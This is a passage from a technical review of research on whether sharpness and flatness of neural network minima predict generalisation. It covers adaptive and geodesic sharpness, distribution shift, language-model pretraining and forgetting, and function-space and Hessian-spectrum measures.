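Most of the networks in the large studies were small convolutional image classifiers trained from scratch. Many models now in use are transformers, which split a text or image into pieces and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention. Developers usually pretrain a transformer on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The data it is later used on may also differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Flatness has predicted the accuracy of such models poorly, and sharper models have often done better on shifted data. In language models, however, flatness seems to affect how much a model retains from pretraining after fine-tuning.

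### Adaptive sharpness in five collections of models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two hypotheses about adaptive sharpness, a measure of sharpness that accounts for the size of each weight. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, which would leave open the possibility of a causal link. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest models generalise well, even if some sharp models do too.

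They tested five collections of models:

- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen hyperparameters
- 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other
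- 200 residual networks (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10
- 200 small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10.

They compared models only within a collection, so the architecture and the examples used to compute sharpness were always the same. This made the test easier than the 2019 study's, where depth and width also varied.

Their main measure is the worst-case version, which lets each weight change by up to a small fraction of its size, such as 0.2%. They computed it with both raw and standardised class scores, since standardising removes the effect of a network's confidence. The table gives Kendall's tau with test error, so a positive value means flatter models tended to make fewer errors. For the ImageNet models, using the generalisation gap instead of test error changed the results only slightly.

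| Models | Test data | Tau, standardised outputs | Tau, raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| | ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| | ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| | ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers find hard) | −0.07 | −0.41 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| | ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 |
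| | ImageNet-Sketch | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| | ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | HANS, three parts | −0.21 to −0.09 | −0.24 to −0.07 |
| ResNets | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| | CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| Small vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 |
| | CIFAR-10-C | −0.23 | −0.63 |

The strong hypothesis fails because no row has a high positive correlation. The weak hypothesis also fails, because among the ImageNet transformers, the flattest models by the raw measure tended to have the highest test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues also added transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which were clearly more accurate than the original 56 but had higher worst-case sharpness.

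The BERT models differ only in their random seed, which determines the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training data. They do about equally well on MNLI, but their accuracy ranges from 5% to 55% on one part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on superficial cues such as shared words. Sharpness did not predict which models had learned the cues. With 50 models, chance often produces tau values of up to about 0.2 in either direction, so most of the BERT results are consistent with no relationship.

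Some other versions of sharpness looked better at first. Average-case sharpness with standardised outputs had taus of 0.42 to 0.46 with the ImageNet error of the 56 vision transformers, and its taus on the shifted datasets were also positive. But for the models pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, the same measure had taus between −0.25 and −0.11. A researcher who had seen only the results for the first 56 models could easily have concluded that this was the right definition of sharpness.

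Andriushchenko and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a small dataset, to test three possible reasons for the failures: the use of transformers, the size of the datasets, and the ImageNet models' incomplete fit to their training data. They measured only networks with a training error of at most 1%, using 48 combinations of sharpness definition and perturbation size. The taus with test error ranged from −0.53 to 0.30 for the ResNets, and all 48 were negative for the transformers.

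Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. The correlation disappeared or reversed when the researchers pooled networks trained with different augmentation. Similarly, some trends in the 2020 contest reversed when Martin and Mahoney pooled networks of different depths. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even among those trained with the same augmentation, and some had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness.

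### Sharpness as a record of the learning rate

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that networks trained with higher learning rates had consistently lower adaptive sharpness in both CIFAR-10 collections, especially within groups that shared the same augmentation. Earlier work on the edge of stability had established a similar link between the learning rate and the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

The link between learning rate and sharpness can explain why the correlation between sharpness and generalisation changes sign, even if sharpness itself has no effect. High learning rates tend to produce flatter networks and often help when a ResNet is trained from scratch, so flatter ResNets tend to generalise better. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate moves the model further from its pretrained weights. CLIP's original features work well on unusual images because they were learned from a much larger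 dataset than ImageNet, and a low learning rate preserves more of them. The CLIP models fine-tuned at low rates were therefore sharper but did better on renditions, drawings and hard photographs.

This also weakens some of the earlier evidence for sharpness. A high learning rate improves generalisation largely by adding noise to the gradient steps. Batch size and momentum also affect that noise, as does weight decay in networks with normalisation layers. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that studies which vary these settings mostly capture "the same underlying trend". If so, the good results for sharpness across batch size, learning rate and weight decay in the 2019 study are not three independent successes.

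### A model in which the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues used a diagonal linear network to show why no single definition of sharpness is likely to suit all data. The network has two weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$, for each input $x_i$, and it predicts

$$\sum_i u_i v_i x_i$$

This is a linear regression with coefficients $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. At a minimum of the squared loss, and leaving out a constant factor, the part of the Hessian that concerns $u_i$ and $v_i$ is

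$$\begin{pmatrix} v_i^2 & u_i v_i \\ u_i v_i & u_i^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0 and $u_i^2 + v_i^2$. As in the earlier two-weight example, rescaling $u_i$ and $v_i$ changes the second eigenvalue but not the prediction. One suitable choice is to make perturbations to $u_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{|u_i/v_i|}$ and perturbations to $v_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{|v_i/u_i|}$. The diagonal entries then both become $|\beta_i|$, and the eigenvalues become 0 and $2|\beta_i|$. For small perturbations, the two kinds of adaptive sharpness are proportional to

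$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_i |\beta_i|, \qquad S_{\max} = \max_i |\beta_i|$$

Both depend only on the function that the network computes, but they can rank solutions in opposite orders:

| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 3.2 | 0.8 |

If the true relationship is sparse, meaning that it involves only a few of the inputs, a small sum is a good sign and average-case sharpness is the better measure. Worst-case sharpness is better if the relationship involves all the inputs about equally. Which case applies cannot be determined from the weights. Scaling each perturbation by the size of the weight, as adaptive sharpness usually does, gives the sum of squares and the largest square instead.

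If the assumption about the inputs holds exactly, only one set of coefficients minimises the loss, so there are no competing solutions to rank. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 diagonal networks on a problem with 200 coefficients, 90% of them truly zero, where many solutions fit the data. The scaled Hessian trace was still close to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and it predicted test loss better than the ordinary trace. The best correlation was only about 0.8, even though the researchers knew that the true coefficients were mostly zero and could choose the measure accordingly.

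### The symmetries of attention

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, offered a different explanation for the failures on transformers. Adaptive sharpness removes the effect of rescaling, but attention layers allow many more changes to the weights that leave the function the same.

An attention layer computes how strongly each piece of the input should draw on every other piece. It does this with a query matrix $W_q$ and a key matrix $W_k$, and the result depends only on their product $W_q W_k^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

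$$(W_q A^{-1})(W_k A^{\top})^{\top} = W_q A^{-1} A\, W_k^{\top} = W_q W_k^{\top}$$

Replacing $W_q$ with $W_q A^{-1}$ and $W_k$ with $W_k A^{\top}$ therefore doesn't change any output. The layer's other two matrices, which determine what information it passes on, have the same symmetry. If all four matrices are square and the same size, half of the layer's weight space is redundant.

Rescaling is the special case in which $A$ is diagonal. Other choices of $A$ mix the columns of the matrices, and adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for that. Suppose the loss is the sum of the squared entries of $W_q W_k^{\top} - I$, where $I$ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. These two settings both have zero loss:

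$$W_q = W_k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The scaled trace is the form that average-case adaptive sharpness takes for small perturbations. It is 8 for the first setting and 80 for the second, although both settings compute the same function.

da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point and define sharpness on the resulting curved space. To do so they need a measure of the size of a perturbation that is the same for every equivalent setting. For two matrices $G$ and $H$ that the network uses only through $GH^{\top}$, and perturbations $\eta_G$ and $\eta_H$, one suitable choice is

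$$\lVert \eta \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big((G^{\top}G)^{-1}\eta_G^{\top}\eta_G + (H^{\top}H)^{-1}\eta_H^{\top}\eta_H\big)$$

Replacing $G$ with $GA^{-1}$ and $\eta_G$ with $\eta_G A^{-1}$ leaves the first term unchanged, because the factors of $A$ cancel inside the trace. The second term works in the same way.

Da Silva and colleagues' measure, geodesic sharpness, is the largest rise in loss over weight perturbations of limited size. It excludes movement along the symmetry directions, which doesn't change the function the network computes. The perturbations follow geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in a curved space. No exact formula is known for these paths in attention layers, so they use a second-order approximation. With a suitable metric, leaving out the second-order term gives the existing adaptive sharpness measures.

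They tested two versions of the measure on 50 diagonal networks, the same 72 CLIP models, and 35 BERT models from the collection that Andriushchenko and colleagues had also sampled. The table gives Kendall's tau between each version and the generalisation gap, which is measured in error for CLIP and BERT. For the diagonal networks, which had almost no training loss, the gap is the test loss.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, first version | Geodesic sharpness, second version |
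|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness had a stronger correlation in every case, which is good evidence that the extra symmetries had been obscuring a relationship. But for the diagonal networks and CLIP, sharper models had smaller generalisation gaps, the reverse of the expected relationship. Ranking CLIP models on the assumption that flatter ones generalise better would order only about 15% of pairs correctly. The result for diagonal networks fits the earlier analysis. When the true solution is sparse, good solutions have a few large coefficients, and worst-case sharpness grows with the largest one.

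da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure's use for prediction is limited until someone can explain when the sign changes. On a new task, a researcher would first need models with known gaps to find out whether sharp or flat is better. The gap may also be a misleading target for the CLIP models. Their training settings varied widely, so a model could have a small gap simply because it fitted its training data less closely.

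### Ranking models for corrupted images

The results for small convolutional networks are more favourable. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* trained three kinds of these networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with corruptions such as noise, and on sequences of slightly altered images. It computed about 40 measures from the original data and scored them using the average correlation $\Psi$ from the 2019 study, sign-errors and a test of model selection.

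Sharpness measures usually correlated positively with the gap on both clean and altered images. Some measures that were weak on clean images did better on altered ones. These included gradient statistics, information criteria (which add a penalty for complexity to the training loss) and calibration error (the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy). The improvements depended on the architecture. On corrupted images, the calibration measures had an average $\Psi$ of 0.355 for Network-in-Network models but only 0.044 and 0.092 for the other two types. Correlations were generally weaker with the drop from clean to altered test accuracy, which leaves out training accuracy.

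The measures' reliability also depended on which training setting differed between the two networks being compared. For Network-in-Network models on corrupted images, many measures did no better than chance when the learning rate differed, but more were reliable when weight decay differed. This weakness matters because the learning rate is one of the settings developers tune most often.

The selection test used each measure to choose one network from a set of candidates. A network's gap is its training accuracy minus its accuracy on the altered images. The measure's normalised regret is the difference between the chosen network's gap and the smallest gap in the set, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. If gaps range from 20 to 40 points and the chosen network has a gap of 23, the regret is 0.15. The table gives averages over 26 sets.

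| Basis for choosing | Normalised regret | Choice among the best 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled by distance from initialisation | 0.132 | 58% |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 65% |
| Ordinary sharpness | 0.144 | 62% |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 58% |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0.206 | 42% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 20% |
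| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 | 23% |

Sharpness was clearly better than a random choice, but its advantage over clean validation accuracy was small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% intervals are 0.084 to 0.188 for the best measure and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy. A developer who can set aside some ordinary labelled images would therefore gain little from computing sharpness. The benchmark also included only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, a limit the researchers had not fixed in advance. Because the target is the gap between performance on the training images and on the altered ones, a network that does badly on both can score well.

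These results are compatible with the negative correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues found on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They computed tau over all the networks at once, including networks with different augmentation, and used test error as the target. $\Psi$ compares networks that differ in one setting, and sharpness also did better within such groups in their ResNet experiments.

### Predictors that use unlabelled data

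If unlabelled examples of the new data are available, a predictor can use the network's outputs on them. One such method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled examples from the original data to find a threshold that the network's confidence exceeds as often as the network is right. For example, if the network is right on 90% of these examples and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of them, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 75% of the unlabelled new examples, ATC predicts an accuracy of 75% on the new data. The prediction is wrong if the shift changes how confidence relates to accuracy, such as by making the network confident in wrong answers.

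Other methods use the agreement between two networks trained with different random seeds. When two networks disagree about an example, at least one of them must be wrong. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a training run produces a network that misclassifies example $x$. With two classes and independent runs,

$$\text{expected error} = \mathbb{E}[p(x)], \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \mathbb{E}\big[2p(x)(1-p(x))\big]$$

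The error and the disagreement between networks can be equal, but don't have to be. If every network is right on the same 80% of the examples and each has an even chance of being right on the rest, both are 10%. If every network instead makes the same mistakes on 10% of the examples, the error is still 10% but the disagreement is zero.

Agreement between networks can badly overstate their accuracy when many of them learn the same misleading cue. Some of the BERT models were wrong on about 95% of one part of HANS. With only two classes, two such models can disagree on at most about 10% of the examples, so their agreement would wrongly suggest that they were accurate.

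*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* did not include ATC or any agreement-based predictor, so its scores can't show how much better than sharpness a predictor that uses unlabelled images would have done. A direct comparison would also need a common target, because ATC estimates accuracy on the new data while the benchmark ranks networks by their gap.

### Flatness at equal pretraining loss

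Language models are pretrained on so much text that their loss on new text is usually close to their training loss, which leaves little generalisation gap for flatness to predict. Researchers have instead asked whether flatness predicts how useful a pretrained model is for other tasks.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models with almost the same pretraining loss. They generated artificial text from known probability rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was close to it. They tested how well a simple classifier performed on a new task using each model's internal features, and measured flatness by the Hessian trace.

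In one collection of transformers, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the models grew, while accuracy on the new task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. The researchers also trained a model with an extra objective designed to make its features less useful. Its pretraining loss matched that of an ordinary model, but its trace was 19.3 instead of 8.0 and its accuracy was 50.2% instead of 55.7%. When they continued training after the loss had stopped improving, the trace kept falling and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another.

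They also proved that stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate drifts towards a smaller trace once it reaches the lowest possible loss. The gradients remain noisy there, because even a perfect model can't predict every word with certainty, and the noise is largest in the directions of highest curvature. For a simple language of matched brackets, they proved that the flattest solution counts left and right brackets, which is useful for other tasks, while some sharper solutions fit the pretraining data with random features.

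The experiments support a connection between flatness and useful features, but they don't isolate flatness as the cause, because model size, training time and the harmful objective could each affect the features directly. The data were also much simpler than real text. Liu and colleagues say that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text currently takes too much computation.

### Sensitivity after long pretraining

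On real text, longer pretraining seems to have the opposite effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. The model kept improving as pretraining grew from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on some general benchmarks. The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

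Those versions had also been saved at different learning rates, so Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million weights in which the learning rate always fell to zero. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. With enough noise, or a high enough learning rate in fine-tuning, the damage eventually outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

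A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ reduces the loss by $\sigma^2$, but the weights that represent it also create a new way for noise to do harm. If the noise has variance $\gamma^2$ and the layers have width $d$, the expected cost is $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. Learning the feature therefore makes the noisy network worse whenever

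$$\sigma < 2d\gamma^2$$

Because later features are weaker, a long enough training run can reach this point even though every new feature improves the network without noise.

Springer and colleagues say that their results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who studied models that had converged, because pretraining on web text rarely converges. Both results can be true, but then flatness has no fixed relationship with the quality of a language model, since ordinary pretraining makes the model both more accurate and more sensitive to changes in its weights.

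### Pretraining for flatness

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to reduce this sensitivity. The pretraining loss has almost no slope where pretraining ends, so under the usual quadratic approximation, the damage from fine-tuning depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. To reduce the curvature, they tried SAM, higher peak learning rates and a shorter learning-rate decay at the end of training.

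All three helped in models of 20 to 150 million weights. One experiment used models of 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. When the models performed equally well on code, their pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. SAM's advantage remained among models with equal pretraining loss, so it was not simply a result of slower training.

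Pretraining loss was lowest when the learning rate decayed over the last 20% of training, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest period tried, gave the best balance between learning code in fine-tuning and forgetting earlier text. SAM models had similar or slightly higher pretraining loss than ordinary ones. Choosing between models by pretraining loss alone would therefore often have meant picking the one that forgot more.

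SAM also worked when introduced late in the training of a larger model. Watts and colleagues used it to train a version of OLMo-2-1B on another 50 billion tokens, after the model had already trained on 4 trillion. Benchmark performance then fell 31% less than with the standard method after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after the weights were compressed to 4 bits each.

This is stronger evidence for a practical benefit of flatness than most of the correlations with test error, partly because forgetting, a rise in the pretraining loss after the weights have moved, is so close to the definition of flatness. It does not imply that a flatter model makes better predictions on new data before its weights are changed. Even a low Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue gives only a weak guarantee about forgetting, because the quadratic approximation holds only for small changes and developers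 often don't know during pretraining in which direction fine-tuning will move the weights.

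## Revised measures: larger perturbations, paired quantities and function-space complexity

Most of the measures tested so far reduce a network to a single number, often one that describes the effect of very small changes to its weights. Newer proposals use two numbers, larger changes, a different summary of the Hessian's eigenvalues, or a quantity that depends only on the function the network computes. Some have done well on collections of models where adaptive sharpness failed. However, most of these successes are in predicting the gap between training and test loss, which depends partly on how confident a network is.

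### Keeping sharpness and complexity apart

In the 2019 study, the measures that merged sharpness and complexity into one number predicted generalisation only moderately well. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* examines whether the merging was the problem. It keeps the two numbers separate and, when one of two networks is lower on both, predicts that this network has the smaller gap in loss. Otherwise it makes no prediction. The contradiction rate is the share of predictions that are wrong, so random guessing would score about 50%.

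The study tests sixteen pairs, made from four sharpness measures and four complexity measures. The sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, both adjusted for the size of each weight, and a version of each that uses larger perturbations. For the trace, the larger version is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\hat{L}(w + \sigma |w| \odot \delta) - \hat{L}(w)\big]$$

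where $\delta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, this approaches half the ordinary adjusted trace. The main results use $\sigma = 0.5$, which typically changes each weight by about half its size.

The first three complexity measures are the familiar norm of the weights, path norm and product of spectral norms. The fourth, the function norm, measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of reference images. To compute it, the researchers subtract each image's average class score from its individual class scores, then take the square root of the sum of squares over all the images. Any two sets of weights that give the same outputs have the same function norm.

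Each of the twelve settings combines one architecture, one dataset and one optimiser, either SGD or AdamW (a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately). Within a setting, the networks differ in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. The researchers kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per setting. The table gives contradiction rates for four of the pairs, all of which use the trace.

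| Networks | Weight norm, tiny perturbations | Weight norm, larger perturbations | Function norm, tiny perturbations | Function norm, larger perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
| WideResNet, SGD | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
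| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, AdamW | 24.5% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled, SGD | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| The same four, SGD and AdamW pooled | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Six architectures pooled across two datasets, SGD | 41.0% | 30.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

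Larger perturbations usually helped, and they mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. They did worst in the transformer without layer normalisation, where they increased the contradiction rate when sharpness was paired with the weight norm. The weight norm also failed when the researchers pooled architectures, while the function norm remained reliable. The function norm's reliability is encouraging because pooling had undermined several earlier measures.

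No pair of quantities worked well for the WideResNet without batch normalisation. The best of the sixteen got 27.7% of its predictions wrong, hardly better than the function norm alone, which ordered 29.1% of network pairs wrongly. The researchers leave open whether this case needs better measurements or a third factor. They also compared several perturbation sizes on the same networks, so the advantage of $\sigma = 0.5$ needs testing on new ones.

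### What a low contradiction rate leaves out

A contradiction rate is not comparable with Kendall's tau, because it ignores every pair of networks on which the two measures disagree. For the ResNet-18 networks without batch normalisation, the larger-perturbation trace orders 19.1% of all pairs wrongly and the function norm orders 16.2% wrongly. The joint contradiction rate is 1.5%, so the two measures agree on only about 67% of pairs.

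Suppose a researcher has to order the other third as well, and does so by guessing. When two measures disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is wrong, so a guess does as well as picking one of the measures at random. If $a$ and $b$ are the measures' separate error rates, the total error is therefore

$$\frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{19.1\% + 16.2\%}{2} \approx 17.7\%$$

This is slightly worse than using the function norm alone. The same formula holds for any two measures without ties. Agreement between sharpness and complexity therefore shows which comparisons to trust, but doesn't by itself rank all the networks better.

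The study's linear regressions are better evidence that the two numbers contain different information. For the same ResNet-18 networks, the trace alone accounts for 53% of the variation in the gap and the function norm alone for 72%, but together they account for 85%. With batch normalisation, the figures are 86%, 20% and 95%. Adding a second predictor can never lower these percentages, but increases this large are unlikely to be accidental. The regressions were fitted to known gaps, so they do not show whether the same coefficients would work for another architecture. When the study pooled architectures and optimisers, the contradiction rate for this pair was low (6.6%), but a linear formula accounted for only 32% of the variation.

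### Whether the gap in loss is an easier target

The function norm may predict the gap in loss partly because both grow with the scale of the outputs. Take a two-class network that labels every training image correctly and 10% of test images wrongly. Suppose the winning class always leads by the same margin $k$. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-k})$ on a correctly labelled image and $\ln(1+e^{k})$ on a wrongly labelled one, and the difference between the two is exactly $k$. The gap in loss is then

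$$0.1\,\big[\ln(1+e^{k}) - \ln(1+e^{-k})\big] = 0.1\,k$$

Doubling the outputs from $k = 5$ to $k = 10$ doubles both the function norm and the gap in loss, which rises from 0.5 to 1.0, but the gap in error stays at 10 percentage points. Among networks like these, the function norm would rank the gaps in loss perfectly but give no information about accuracy.

Output scale could also explain why measures based on tiny perturbations predict generalisation so badly. Greater confidence makes a network look flatter to these measures but increases its gap in loss. In the earlier one-weight example, doubling the weight made the model look 37 times flatter. With $\sigma = 0.5$, doubling it hardly changes the average rise in loss, from about 0.065 to 0.062, because some perturbations are large enough to reverse the prediction, and a confident wrong prediction has a high loss. The experiments fit this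 explanation. Among the vision transformers with layer normalisation, the ordinary adjusted trace ordered 84.8% of pairs wrongly, so flatter networks usually had larger gaps in loss.

The study uses the gap in loss throughout, so it does not show how well the pairs would predict the gap in error. But larger perturbations must detect something besides output scale, because magnitude-aware sharpness, which also allows perturbations large enough to cause training errors, was among the best predictors of the gap in error in the 2019 study.

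Perturbations this large may not measure the flatness of a minimum. *Rényi Sharpness* argues that once a perturbation raises the loss from about 0.001 to 5.2, the weights are no longer near the minimum. On that view, the larger-perturbation trace is better described as a test of resistance to noise.

### The probability of the learned function

Another approach considers every set of weights that computes the same function, rather than the region around one set. The function prior $P(f)$ is the probability that a network computes the function $f$ when its weights are drawn at random, as at the start of training. Rescaling layers or changing coordinates can't affect $P(f)$, as long as the distribution of the random weights is transformed too, because it depends only on the function. It also avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found, since the probabilities add up to one.

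Valle-Pérez and Louis used this idea to derive their marginal-likelihood bound. The marginal likelihood $P(S)$ is the probability that a random network labels all $m$ training examples correctly, which is the sum of $P(f)$ over every function that fits them. A simplified version of the argument has three steps:

1. A function with true error above $\epsilon$ fits $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$. The average total prior probability of such bad functions that still fit the data is therefore no higher than this.
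2. By Markov's inequality, this total is at most $(1-\epsilon)^m/\delta$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets.
3. If a researcher now draws a function at random from those that fit, in proportion to their prior probabilities, the chance of drawing a bad one is at most $(1-\epsilon)^m/(\delta P(S))$.

Setting the last expression equal to a small probability $\gamma$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the bound, apart from a correction that is needed because $\epsilon$ then depends on the training set. The full version is

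$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) < \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}{m-1}$$

For example, with 10,000 training examples, two classes, and $\delta$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 0.01, the bound would be 50.1% if random networks produced every possible labelling equally often, because $P(S)$ would be $2^{-10{,}000}$. That is no better than guessing. If $P(S)$ is $e^{-1{,}000}$, which is still tiny but far larger, the bound is 9.7%. The bound is therefore low when the architecture already favours functions that fit the data, and it rises when the labels are random.

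Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures, from fully connected networks to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on five image datasets. The bound was lower than the error rate of random guessing, and it tracked the error as they varied the dataset, the share of wrong labels, the architecture and the number of training examples. It also captured the difference between two ways of pooling image features. They proved that, for large training sets, the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible if error falls as a power of the number of examples. The PAC-Bayes measure that Zhang and Louis examined had failed to distinguish easy datasets from hard ones.

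However, the bound does not account for how a network was trained. $P(S)$ depends on the architecture and the data, so two networks with the same architecture that fit the same data have the same bound, regardless of optimiser, learning rate or batch size. Of the seven settings in the 2019 study, only depth and width could change the bound, and Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that it also fails to capture the effect of width.

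The method of estimating $P(S)$ explains why. The probability is far too small to measure by sampling networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis use a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become very wide. In this limit, training barely changes the hidden features, so the estimate can't reflect feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal features to the data. The guarantee is also limited to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, so it applies to ordinary training only if training finds functions with roughly the same probabilities.

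In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues instead used the prior probability of the individual function, $P(f)$. Networks that fit all the training labels agree on the training images, so the function has to include their predictions on other images, whose true labels aren't needed. In their image experiments, $\log P(f)$ predicted test accuracy more robustly than flatness did, and it stayed correlated with accuracy under optimisers that disrupted flatness's correlation. The function-space approach can therefore distinguish between trained networks, although the bound still assigns the same value to all of them. Louis is an author of both these studies and of the later work on fragile measures, so the evidence for this approach comes largely from one group.

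### The shape of the Hessian's spectrum

Two other proposals keep the Hessian but summarise its eigenvalues differently. *Rényi Sharpness* measures how unevenly the curvature of one layer is spread over directions. It divides each eigenvalue by the trace, so that they add up to one like probabilities, and computes the negative of their Rényi entropy:

$$-H_\alpha = -\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\operatorname{tr}(H)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

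The order $\alpha$ determines how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. A lower value of the measure means a more even spectrum, and a network with a more even spectrum should generalise better because no direction is much steeper than the others.

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use a soft rank, which roughly counts the directions whose curvature is large compared with the weight-decay coefficient $c$:

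$$\operatorname{tr}\big(H(H+cI)^{-1}\big) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + c}$$

Each eigenvalue much larger than $c$ counts as almost one, and each eigenvalue much smaller than $c$ counts as almost zero. Three invented spectra show how the measures differ:

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Rényi sharpness, order 2 | Soft rank, $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 4 | −1.39 | 3.90 |
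| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 13 | −0.40 | 3.72 |
| 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −1.39 | 1.14 |

Rényi sharpness rates the uneven spectrum as the sharpest and the other two as equal. Soft rank rates the uneven spectrum as slightly flatter than the first, and the third as much flatter than both. At a fixed trace, the two measures always rate opposite kinds of spectrum as flatter, so the same simple explanation can't account for the success of both.

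### Evidence for Rényi sharpness

Rescaling a layer multiplies all the eigenvalues of its Hessian by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by the trace. The measure therefore stays the same when a whole layer is rescaled, but rescaling one hidden unit can still change it because that affects only some of the layer's weights.

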